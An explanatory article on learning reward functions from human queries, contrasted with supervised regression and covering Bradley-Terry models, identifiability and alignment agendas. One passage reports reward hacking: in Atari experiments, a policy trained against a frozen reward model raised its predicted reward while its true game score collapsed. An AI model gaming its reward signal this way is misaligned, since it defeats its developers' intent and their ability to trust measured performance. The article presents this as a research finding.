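# Reward learning as a statistical problem: how learning a reward function from queries differs from supervised regression

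## What is being estimated when a reward function is learned from queries?

In reward learning, a part of machine learning, a program estimates what a person wants from that person's answers to questions, then acts on the estimate. It builds on reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a reward rule that somebody has written down, but for many tasks nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People who cannot write the rule can often still tell which of two attempts went better. In the same paper, 900 such answers, collected in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Developers of large language models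 use the same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to bring a model's replies closer to the ones people prefer.

Learning a reward function from queries looks like ordinary statistical estimation, in that a model of an unknown function is fitted to noisy data, but it is less obvious than in textbook regression what the data measure.

### A robot that gathers food

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot on a small grid with walls, a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot has only four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Suppose four moves take it past the cherry and then to either the apple or the corn.

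The *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each situation or step, higher meaning more wanted. Let the person's true rewards be 1 for the cherry, 2 for the corn and 3 for the apple. The *return* is the total reward along a course of behaviour, so the apple route has a return of 4 and the corn route a return of 3. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions, and it is the thing the robot finally uses. Where chance plays a part, or where later rewards count for less, a policy's return is an expected, discounted sum:

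$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

with $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ a discount factor of at most 1. A *query* is a question the learner puts to the person about the reward, such as "apple or corn?", and the person who answers is the *respondent*.

### The regression baseline

Suppose the robot also had to predict the weight of each piece of food from a photograph. This is ordinary supervised regression. The inputs $x_i$ are photographs, and a kitchen scale supplies the labels, $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where $f(x_i)$ is the true weight and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that averages to zero. The learner chooses the function $g$ that makes the mean squared error

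$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - g(x_i)\big)^2$$

as small as possible. To test the result, one takes new photographs from the same source, weighs the food, and computes the squared error again. If that number is low, the job is done.

*Active Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Sharkov, Ahmad and Jeewajee, splits the expected error at any input into three parts: label noise, which no learner can remove; squared bias, from a model that is wrong on average; and variance, from the particular data the learner happened to get. The slides also describe a 1996 method by Cohn in which a regression learner picks its own data. For each candidate input, the method estimates how much labelling it would reduce the average variance, using the current model's estimate in place of the missing label. It then requests the label expected to reduce variance most and retrains. Regression learners can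 therefore choose their own questions, although the textbook version of regression uses a fixed sample.

In the weighing example, nobody sees $f(x)$ without noise either. Regression is still manageable because each label is the target plus an error, so the average of many readings approaches the apple's weight.

### From answers to a reward function

Reward learning runs in a loop:

1. Choose a query from those available.
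2. Put it to the respondent and store the answer.
3. Update the *reward model*, which is the learner's current estimate of the reward function.
4. Optimise a policy against the reward model, and go back to the first step.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time. While a policy trained on the current reward model, the system cut its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and sent pairs of clips to human contractors, who took an average of three to five seconds per pair. A contractor could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. The system then trained the reward model on all the answers so far. Each simulated robotics task used 700 human answers, and each Atari game used 5,500.

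The goal is a policy with a high true return. Lindner and colleagues usually score a learner by its *regret*, the true return of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner chose. In the food task, a robot that takes the corn route has a regret of 1, no matter how accurately it has estimated the pear's reward.

The third step needs an *answer model*, an assumed probability of each answer given the reward function and the query. A scale that reads 150 grams has more or less reported the weight, whereas the answer "apple" contains no number at all. The usual choice for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a respondent prefers option $A$ to option $B$ as

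$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring $A$ equal the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability of preferring $A$ is 50%. It rises to 73% when $A$'s reward is higher by 1, and to 95% when it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo ratings of chess, where a difference in points predicts how often one player beats another. Since only differences enter the formula, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences.

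To fit the model, the learner looks for the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. Write $d_i = r(A_i) - r(B_i)$ for the reward gap in query $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the respondent chose $A_i$ and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ c_i \log \sigma(d_i) + (1-c_i)\log \sigma(-d_i)\Big],$$

and the maximum likelihood estimate is the reward function that makes it largest.

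One comparison, repeated, can be fitted by hand. Let the robot ask "apple or corn?" 100 times, of a respondent whose answers vary independently, and let the apple win 75 times. With a single unknown gap $d$ the log-likelihood is $75\log\sigma(d) + 25\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $75 - 100\,\sigma(d)$, which is zero where $\sigma(d) = 0.75$. Solving for $d$ gives

$$\hat d = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10,$$

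close to the true gap of 1. With 70 wins the estimate would be 0.85 and with 80 it would be 1.39, so five answers more or five fewer do not move it by the same amount. With 100 wins there is no finite estimate at all, because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows. A regression learner that got the same label 100 times would be in an excellent position. Here the learner needs a prior or a penalty on large rewards to get any sensible number.

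Unlike an average of scale readings, the estimate also depends on the answer model. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the respondent answers at random, reasoning that people make errors at a constant rate however obvious the choice. Under that assumption the probability of "apple" is $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(d)$, and the same 75 wins give a gap of $\ln 3.5$, or about 1.25. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a probit model, which replaces $\sigma$ with the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The learner cannot determine which curve is right from 75 wins in a hundred alone.

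Real tasks have too many options to give each its own reward, so the learner describes each option by a list of features $\phi$ and often takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them, $r = \eta^\top \phi$. The difference in reward between two options is $\eta^\top(\phi_A - \phi_B)$, so the fit becomes a logistic regression on feature differences (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For language models, the prompt is the state and the reply is the action. The features come from inside the network (4,096 numbers per reply in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and a small added layer turns them into a score.

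*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this statistical work from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper through Ford's 1957 large-sample theory to Bockenholt, who recast the model as a special logistic regression in 1988. It is special because the probabilities for all pairs must come from one score per option, whereas an unrestricted classifier could give every pair its own probability. If the apple beats the corn 75% of the time, and the corn beats the pear 75% of the time, the model must give the apple a 90% chance of beating the pear, even if that pair was never queried.

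Liu and colleagues call reward modelling a supervised learning problem with preferences as labels. This is accurate for predicting answers, since the predictions can be checked against held-out comparisons. The reward itself cannot be checked this way, because it is a quantity used to compute the predictions and does not appear in any held-out data. Its definition is also unsettled. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) takes the target to be the evaluation a person would reach after processing everything relevant, and treats an actual answer as a measurement filtered through limited attention. Maximum likelihood recovers the score that best explains people's answers, but whether that score is the considered evaluation depends on how they answered.

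### Kinds of query

Comparisons are the most common query, but there are others, and the resemblance to regression depends heavily on which one the learner uses.

*Ratings of states* are the simplest. The respondent gives the apple a number, $y = r(\text{apple}) + \varepsilon$. If three ratings come back as 2.5, 3.3 and 3.5, the least-squares estimate of the reward is 3.1. This estimation step is ordinary regression. Lindner and colleagues note that in this case their own method reduces to standard Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian way of fitting a smooth function that also reports how uncertain the fit is at each point. The target, the labels and the loss are the same as for the kitchen scale, although the robot still has to turn the estimates into a route and may still have to decide which foods to ask about.

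Learning from *ratings of trajectories*, or whole stretches of behaviour, is still linear regression, but each rating is the sum of several unknown rewards. If the apple route is rated 4 and the corn route 3, the cherry, apple and corn could be worth 1, 3 and 2, or 2, 2 and 1. The apple is worth one more than the corn in both cases, and a rating of the cherry alone would determine all three values. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses this structure for data that record only each trajectory's total reward. It splits the data in two, estimates the reward of each step by least squares on one part, and uses those estimates to fill in the missing step rewards in the other.

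*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses a form of query between a rating and a comparison. The respondent sees two robot paths and moves a slider between −1 and 1 to show how strongly they prefer one. In the paper's model, the slider's position is proportional to the reward gap, with Gaussian noise, until it saturates at the ends. A slider with only three positions reduces to a choice between "first", "second" and "about equal". The answer is a number, but the learner has to estimate how large a reward gap the end of the slider represents, along with the reward itself.

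A learner can also query a designer by offering a choice among *candidate reward functions*. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing the usual trial and error over reward functions with a series of these queries. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes such a query as a set of candidates from which the person picks the one that best brings about the desired behaviour. For example, one candidate might reward only apples and the other only corn. Both are wrong for a designer who likes apples, corn and cherries. But the first sends the robot down the apple route, which the designer prefers, and the second sends it down the corn route, so the designer will tend to pick the first. The learner treats that choice as evidence about the true reward, without assuming that the chosen candidate is correct.

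A single answer model can cover all the queries that ask for a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing option $c$ from a set $C$ as

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \bar r(c)\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \bar r(c')\big)},$$

where $\bar r(c)$ is the expected return of the behaviour that $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model. The two candidate reward functions stand for routes with returns of 4 and 3, so the designer picks the apple rule 73% of the time, and the answer carries the same information as a direct comparison of the routes. Jeon and colleagues fit demonstrations into the formula as well, and even the act of switching a robot off, which they read as a preference for "what it did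 so far, then standing still" over what it was about to do.

Ratings make the statistics easy, but researchers use comparisons mostly because people have trouble giving ratings. Bıyık and colleagues note that people find it difficult to assign reward values, and Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores. Christiano and colleagues also tried giving the learner the exact total reward of each clip, which it fitted by squared error. On the robotics tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, even though the numbers had no human error in them, probably because the scale of the rewards varied a great deal, they suggest. On Atari, where they had clipped the rewards, neither approach was consistently better.

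For language models, the evidence somewhat favors ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected preferences for replies that already had ratings to compare the two kinds of training on matched data, and ended up combining them. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression on ratings beat Bradley-Terry training by a large margin across a pool of base models, though by much less for the stronger ones. The preference data left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart, which may account for some of the gap. The better format probably depends on whether people can use a rating scale consistently for the task, which has to be tested case by case.

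With comparisons, reward learning departs from the regression baseline in five respects, several of which it shares with older statistical problems.

| | Ordinary regression | Reward learning from comparisons | Also found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent target | Each label is the target plus noise | Answers depend on reward gaps; no label contains the reward | Logistic regression |
| Information that depends on the unknown | In a linear model with constant noise, the choice of inputs fixes the precision in advance | How much an answer tells depends on the gap the learner is trying to estimate | Logistic regression |
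| Policy as the goal | Low error on new inputs from the same source | High true return of the policy optimised against the estimate | Bandit problems |
| Assumed answer model | Averaging works if the noise averages to zero | The learner needs an assumed curve to turn choices into rewards | Logistic regression |
| Learner-chosen data | Usually a fixed sample | The learner picks the queries, often from its current policy's behaviour | Active learning |

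## How has alignment research framed reward learning as an estimation problem?

Researchers had two ways of estimating what a person wants long before anyone trained a language model on comparisons. Computer scientists inferred a reward function from people's behavior, while decision theorists asked people questions and tried to ask as few as possible. Alignment researchers later took up the same estimation problem but changed what they counted as data and as success.

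### Watching a person act

In inverse reinforcement learning, the data are optimal behaviour and the unknown is the reward function that the behaviour maximises. This reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for a policy. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. Two of them need the person's entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell intended the method for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what reward a natural system is maximising.

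Suppose the person in the food task walks the apple route. Rewards of 1 for the cherry, 2 for the corn and 3 for the apple explain the walk, but so do rewards of 1, 2 and 100. Rewards of zero everywhere also explain it, since every route is then equally good. Ng and Russell call this problem, that many reward functions fit the same behavior, degeneracy. They described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then used a heuristic to pick the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

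If rewards must lie between 0 and 3, and the only alternative is the corn route, this heuristic gives the apple a reward of 3 and the corn 0. The robot can then copy the walk perfectly. But if it later has to choose between one apple and two ears of corn, it will take the apple, even though the person values the two ears at 4 and the apple at 3. Watching the same walk a thousand times would not have prevented this, because the corn's reward of 0 came from the heuristic, not the data.

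### Asking before deciding

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, studied whether a pregnant woman should have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, both of which raise the risk of miscarriage, or no test. The best choice depends heavily on her utility function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome. Their model had 108 outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one. Doctors had often used a single utility function for everyone, so they recommended testing to all women over 35.

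Chajewska and colleagues treated the woman's utility function as a random variable. Their program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other patients, and narrows it with each answer. Its queries are "standard gambles", in which a person chooses between an outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. In the food task, suppose the apple has a utility of 1 and going hungry has a utility of 0. A query might offer the person a choice between the corn for certain and a 50% chance of the apple. If they take the corn, its utility is at least 0.5. The lottery puts the answers on a numerical scale, so the program doesn't need a Bradley-Terry curve, as long as people answer the gambles correctly.

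To choose a question, the program calculates its value of information, the expected improvement in the final decision. Say the robot can fetch the corn for certain or try for the apple with a 60% chance of success, and that the corn's utility could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Its average is 0.5, so the robot should try for the apple, with an expected utility of 0.6. Now let it ask the 50% question first. Half the time the person takes the corn, the corn's average utility rises to 0.75, and the robot fetches it. Otherwise the robot tries for the apple as before. The expected utility becomes

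$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.675,$$

so the question is worth 0.075. A gamble at 60%, where the robot's two plans tie, is worth slightly more, 0.08. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question about an outcome always lies at a point where two plans tie, which cuts an infinite range of possible questions down to a short list.

The program stops asking questions when the expected regret of its recommended plan falls below a threshold, so it does not need an accurate estimate of all 108 utilities. The test used 51 utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from pregnant women. With the looser of two thresholds, the program asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average utility loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the loss was 0.001 to 0.015. The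 worst single loss under the looser threshold was 0.28, so some women still got poor advice despite the low average loss. The test also treated the elicited utilities as correct, although the paper notes that many people answer such questions inconsistently.

A program that evaluates questions one at a time can also stop asking too early. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the program has no information about which two are the good ones. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a seventh, safe decision guarantees an outcome worth about 0.75. Before any questions, a risky decision has an expected utility of 0.35. If the program learns that the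 sixth outcome is a good one, two possible pairs remain, and the best risky decision rises only to 0.725, still below the safe decision. No single answer can change the decision, so every question has a value of zero and the program asks none. Yet two or three well-chosen questions, with a penalty of 0.02 each, would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to about 0.95.

Boutilier therefore modelled the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem with a hidden state. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each step, the program either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes a final decision. The user answers wrongly with a fixed probability, no matter how close the choice is. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, and his approximate planner frequently looped or asked nonsensical questions.

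Decision theorists had already treated the reward as unobserved, modeled answers as noisy, and measured success by the resulting decision. But Boutilier's largest abstract test had 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, and the program was given the probability of each outcome under each decision. A robot in a new house or a language model writing replies has no short list of outcomes or table of these probabilities.

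### Reward modelling as a research programme

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed reward learning as a general route to alignment, which they define as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They split the problem into learning a reward function from the user's feedback (the "What?") and then training a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise it (the "How?"). Any kind of feedback can serve as data. The approach succeeds if the policy does what the user intends, even when the task is too complex for anyone to list its outcomes.

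The split is attractive mainly because a user only has to judge results. Inverse reinforcement learning, in its basic form, assumes that people communicate a wish by acting on it. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning would have to make it at eight for several days, when it would be much easier to say so. Leike and colleagues also want agents that can do things their users cannot, which is hard to teach by demonstration. They assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They acknowledge that the second assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be as hard as finding it.

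They suggest using the same method to train assistants that help people evaluate tasks they cannot evaluate unaided. A person judging a fantasy novel, for example, could use one system that summarises the plot and another that checks the spelling. They leave open whether errors in the assistants would accumulate in the systems that people train with their help.

A short argument shows that a suitable reward function exists. Take the set of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, and give reward only to members of that set. If the set is not empty, a policy that is optimal for this reward will behave acceptably. Leike and colleagues are clear about how little this settles. A real reward model must also be able to represent the function, learn it from an affordable amount of data and generalise correctly, and the policy must then come close to the optimum. They list five obstacles:

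- The amount of feedback needed may be too expensive. With unlimited data from the right distribution and a large enough model, they argue, a learner could find the correct reward function, if necessary by storing it in a lookup table. (For comparisons this needs a qualification, because some different reward functions predict exactly the same answers.)
- The feedback may come from the wrong distribution. A policy needs reward estimates for places it has not yet visited, in order to decide whether to go there.
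- The policy may exploit the reward model, which they call reward hacking. In an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that they reproduce, a new agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its actual game score collapsed.
- Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, so the system has to learn that they are bad without trying them.
- The policy may fail to maximise even a correct reward function, for instance because it explored too little. They call this the reward-result gap.

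Cost and distribution shift are familiar problems in supervised regression. Reward hacking is less familiar there because ordinary regression involves no search for inputs on which the prediction is too high. The reward-result gap is not an estimation error.

One remedy that Leike and colleagues discuss is a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. The system could use these estimates to choose the most informative states to ask about, much as Chajewska's program chose its gambles, or to defer to a person when uncertainty is high. They also point out that a researcher can check the reward model separately from the policy. Ibarz and colleagues did so in nine Atari games. The learned reward followed the true score well in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert, and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. They could make this comparison only because Atari games keep score. User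 intentions have no such score, and Leike and colleagues concede that popular deep networks have a "dire lack" of theoretical guarantees that might substitute for one.

### One likelihood for every kind of feedback

Leike and colleagues left open how a system should interpret different forms of feedback. Jeon and colleagues meant their formula for how a person chooses from a set of options to cover all these forms of feedback. To apply it, a researcher has to specify the set of options the person chose from, which may be implicit, and a "grounding function" that translates each option into robot behaviour. This translation is necessary because the learner can compute a reward for a trajectory but not for a sentence or a push.

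When a person pushes a robot's arm aside, for instance, the options are all the pushes they could have made, and the grounding function turns each push into a smoothly bent version of the robot's planned path. An instruction stands for the trajectories that comply with it. Even a tidy row of shoes by the door can be evidence, since someone made the effort to arrange them. In each case the learner applies Bayes' rule,

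$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r),$$

where $c$ is the option chosen from the set $C$ and $P(r)$ is the learner's earlier belief about the reward function. The unknown is again a random variable, as it was for Chajewska and colleagues, but now almost anything a person does can serve as data.

How much the robot learns from a choice depends on the option set. It learns nothing about the cherry from a comparison between the apple route and the corn route, because both routes pass it. Suppose instead that the person walks the apple route, and that they could have taken a detour around the cherry on the way to either food. The robot initially thinks it equally likely that the cherry is worth 1 or −1 to them, and the detour changes nothing else. With $\beta = 1$, a person who likes the cherry passes it 73% of the time, and one who dislikes it passes it 27% of the time. After seeing the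 person pass the cherry, the robot should be 73% confident that they like it.

If a wall blocked the detour and the robot failed to notice, it would draw the same conclusion even though the walk gave no evidence about cherries. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Implicit options let a learner use behaviour even when nobody could list every alternative, but the learner may be wrong about which alternatives were available.

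The reliability parameter $\beta$ also connects this approach to the older one. In the limit of infinite $\beta$, the person never makes a mistake, and each choice rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better. For demonstrations, this leaves the set that Ng and Russell described. With a finite $\beta$, a choice that would be surprising under a reward function makes that function less likely without eliminating it. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as the least committal model of a person who, on average, gets within a fixed distance of the best reward. This is a reason to start with it when little else is known, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. Jeon and colleagues also had to modify some earlier methods slightly to make them fit, including learning from the off switch and from rewards and punishments.

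### Skalse's questions for a theory

Once reward learning has a likelihood, we can ask the same questions about it that statisticians ask about any estimator. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse (2025) asks whether a system that learned from human feedback forever would eventually arrive at a good reward function. If it would, how much data would it need, and can we prove a bound on its error from a finite sample? If it wouldn't, what errors would remain? Skalse also asks how badly the method fails when its assumptions about people are slightly wrong, for example when it assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and they don't.

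These questions presuppose some measure of how far a learned reward function is from the right one. In regression the obvious choice is the squared difference between the two functions, but Skalse argues that ordinary numerical distance is a poor guide here. Write the rewards of the cherry, the corn and the apple in that order:

$$r_1 = (1,\ 2,\ 3) \quad\text{and}\quad r_2 = (100,\ 200,\ 300): \quad \text{distance } 370,\ \text{same ranking of all policies}$$

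$$r_3 = (0.01,\ 0.02,\ 0.03) \quad\text{and}\quad r_4 = (-0.01,\ -0.02,\ -0.03): \quad \text{distance } 0.07,\ \text{opposite rankings}$$

Every policy's return under $r_2$ is exactly 100 times its return under $r_1$, so a robot that maximises one also maximises the other, yet $r_2$ has a very large squared error as an estimate of $r_1$. The squared error of $r_4$ as an estimate of $r_3$ is very small, but a robot that maximised $r_4$ would avoid all the food its owner likes. Dividing each reward function by its length before comparing them fixes both cases, because the distance between $r_1$ and $r_2$ becomes 0 and the distance between $r_3$ and $r_4$ becomes 2, the largest possible. Other changes besides rescaling also preserve the ranking of policies, so a complete measure has to account for them too.

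Skalse wants a distance that is small exactly when two reward functions are similar in a way that matters for behaviour. Researchers could use it to study how much true return a policy loses as the learned reward moves further from the right one, and whether the loss is gradual or sudden. They could also study how to optimise a reward function that is known to be wrong by up to a certain amount, since simply maximising it may not be best. The agenda also covers whether to express goals as reward functions at all, since people might want things that no ordinary reward function can represent.

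He gives two reasons for the work. First, he thinks reward maximisation is the only way of specifying goals that does not limit a system to what people already know how to do. Second, he wants quantitative guarantees for very powerful systems, with assumptions explicit enough for others to audit, and he doubts that purely empirical methods can provide them. He reports substantial progress on most of his questions and thinks that, with more attention, a mathematical theory of how to specify goals could take one to three years. This is his estimate for his own programme, which he says does not address whether a trained system ends up pursuing the goal it was given.

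### Guarantees for a learner that may abstain

*Learning Theory*, part of a public research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), groups preference learning with scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot easily judge it. According to the agenda, a learner can reduce distribution shift by continuing to train on its own recent behaviour, but the resulting guarantee covers only average regret. An average regret of 0.01 over 10,000 decisions is compatible with 9,999 perfect decisions and one with a regret of 100. This may be tolerable for a robot fetching food, but AISI is concerned with uses in which a single error could cause large-scale harm.

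One possible answer is to let the system abstain. AISI asks for principled methods that let an agent abstain on unsafe or low-confidence items while the overseer learns as much as possible and overall regret stays bounded. It says it knows of no earlier work on one version of this problem, which concerns oversight methods that abstain on unsafe questions.

The regret bound matters because a system could otherwise avoid mistakes by always abstaining. A robot that always stands still never brings the wrong food, but its regret in the food task is 4 every time. Abstention also removes data. The cases a system declines are often those where its reward model is weakest, and the model will stay weak there unless someone answers questions about them. A regression learner can also refuse to predict, but in reward learning the refusal affects both the return the person gets and what the learner learns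 next.

### Is estimation the hard part?

Paul Christiano, lead author of the backflip experiment, has argued that all of this may address the easier part of the problem. In a post on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, he removes every statistical difficulty by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, which he considers wide open even under these assumptions.

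The table would include the person's reply to every possible query, so asking questions instead of watching behaviour does not avoid the difficulty. Suppose the table shows that the person always reaches for the corn. They may prefer corn, or they may enjoy the apple more but reach for the corn out of habit, and defend the habit when asked. Both explanations fit every entry in the table, but the best route depends on which one is true.

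Ordinary machine learning chooses between models by accuracy, but these models are equally accurate, so accuracy can't decide between them. A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate that person. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and the answer model specifies this. In Christiano's words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." He accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will be for designing a city or running a company.

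Leike and colleagues start from a more optimistic premise, that most people manage to learn what others want. This is some evidence that the problem is not hopeless, but people share many habits and biases with the people they are trying to understand, and a machine may not. Leike and colleagues raise a similar worry when they note that agents without human inductive biases may solve tasks in surprising ways.

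Skalse agrees with Christiano that no model of human behaviour will be perfectly accurate, but disagrees about what follows. A roughly plausible account of human mistakes may be enough if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. If they can cause large ones, he writes, researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning. How large the resulting errors can be is a mathematical question that researchers can study without a finished theory of human psychology.

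The reply seems right but incomplete. A theorem can establish that the policy's regret stays below a certain level if people's answers stay within a certain distance of a stated model, but it cannot establish that people answer that way. For the person who always reaches for the corn, no amount of data in the table would establish it either. A theorem can, however, identify the assumption that separates the two accounts, for example that habit affects what the person reaches for but not how they rate a meal afterwards. Psychologists and the person concerned can then argue about whether that assumption is true, which they could not do while it was hidden in a choice of likelihood.

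## What could unlimited answers reveal about the reward?

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Identifiability comes before any question of sample size, because a learner cannot determine from 700 answers what it could not determine from infinitely many.

Identifiability is rarely a problem in regression. Suppose the task is to predict an item's weight from its photograph. Repeated weighings determine an apple's weight, and the function stays unknown only for inputs the data doesn't cover, such as melons when all the photographs are of apples and corn.

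Under the Bradley-Terry model, even unlimited answers to "apple or corn?" determine only the difference between the two rewards, because adding the same constant to both doesn't change the probability of each answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if the model is right, the fit recovers people's preferences, but only for the pairs in the data. Suppose the robot asks people to compare the apple with the corn and the cherry with the pear, but never an item from one pair with an item from the other. A different constant could then be added to each pair's rewards, so no number of answers would show whether the apple has a higher reward than the cherry. By contrast, weighing an apple and a cherry separately would show which is heavier.

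Similarly, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify only the weights that affect differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. When every route in the data takes four moves, the weight on route length cancels out of every difference. Researchers usually get a unique estimate by adding a convention, such as requiring the rewards to average zero, but this adds no information about the person.

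### When an ambiguity is harmless

A robot that only has to choose between the apple and the corn does not need to know the constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general way to tell harmless ambiguity from harmful ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a source of data as a function $D$ that takes a reward function $r$ and returns everything a learner would see with unlimited data. For noisy comparisons, $D(r)$ is the list of all answer probabilities. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $D$ returns the same data for both, and these groups form the *invariance partition* of $D$. With unlimited data, the learner can identify the right group but not the right reward function within it.

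The use of the reward is a function too. Let $T(r)$ be the result the learner wants, such as the set of optimal policies. The data suffice for that use if, for all pairs of reward functions,

$$D(r_1) = D(r_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; T(r_1) = T(r_2).$$

Comparisons between the apple route and the corn route, for example, don't determine the cherry's reward. They are enough to choose between the two routes, but not to decide whether to detour around the cherry. If the robot will never face that detour, it gains nothing by asking more questions about cherries.

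Any quantity that a learner computes from the data inherits the data's ambiguity about the reward, so better processing cannot remove it. The framework assumes that the learner knows the environment and has a correct model of how answers depend on the reward.

### Changes that leave the data as they were

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that keep a reward function in that group. Their reward $r(s,a,s')$ can depend on the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$.

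*Potential shaping* assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, with 0 for states where the episode ends. The new reward is

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without discounting, the food task can be treated as two steps, from the start to the cherry and from the cherry to the apple or the corn, where the episode ends. If the cherry's square has a potential of 5 and every other square has 0, the step onto the cherry earns a reward of 6 instead of 1, the step to the apple −2 instead of 3, and the step to the corn −3 instead of 2. The apple route still returns 4 in total, and the corn route 3. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

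*Redistribution over next states* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Say the robot shakes a branch and an apple falls half the time. A reward of 3 if it falls and 0 if it doesn't averages 1.5, and so does a reward of −7 if it falls and 10 if it doesn't, so every policy has the same expected return under both.

A *zero-preserving monotonic change* keeps the order of all single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero. For example, it can change the rewards for the cherry, the corn and the apple from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 100. The order of the foods stays the same, but the cherry and the corn together used to be worth as much as the apple and are now worth far less than it. *Positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, is a special case that also keeps the order of policies.

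The loosest kind of change only has to keep the same actions optimal. At the cherry, for example, the apple must remain the best choice, but the corn can be worse by 0.1 or by 1,000.

### What each kind of data leaves open

For each source of data, Skalse and colleagues prove which of these changes it cannot reveal. In the table, an impossible step is one the environment never allows, and an unreachable step is one that cannot occur in any episode starting from a permitted state. A clip is any stretch of behaviour, including an empty one.

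| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy (Bradley-Terry) comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | Always positive scaling and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, every zero-preserving monotonic change |
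| Noiseless comparisons of whole episodes | At least positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable steps; the full extent is unknown |
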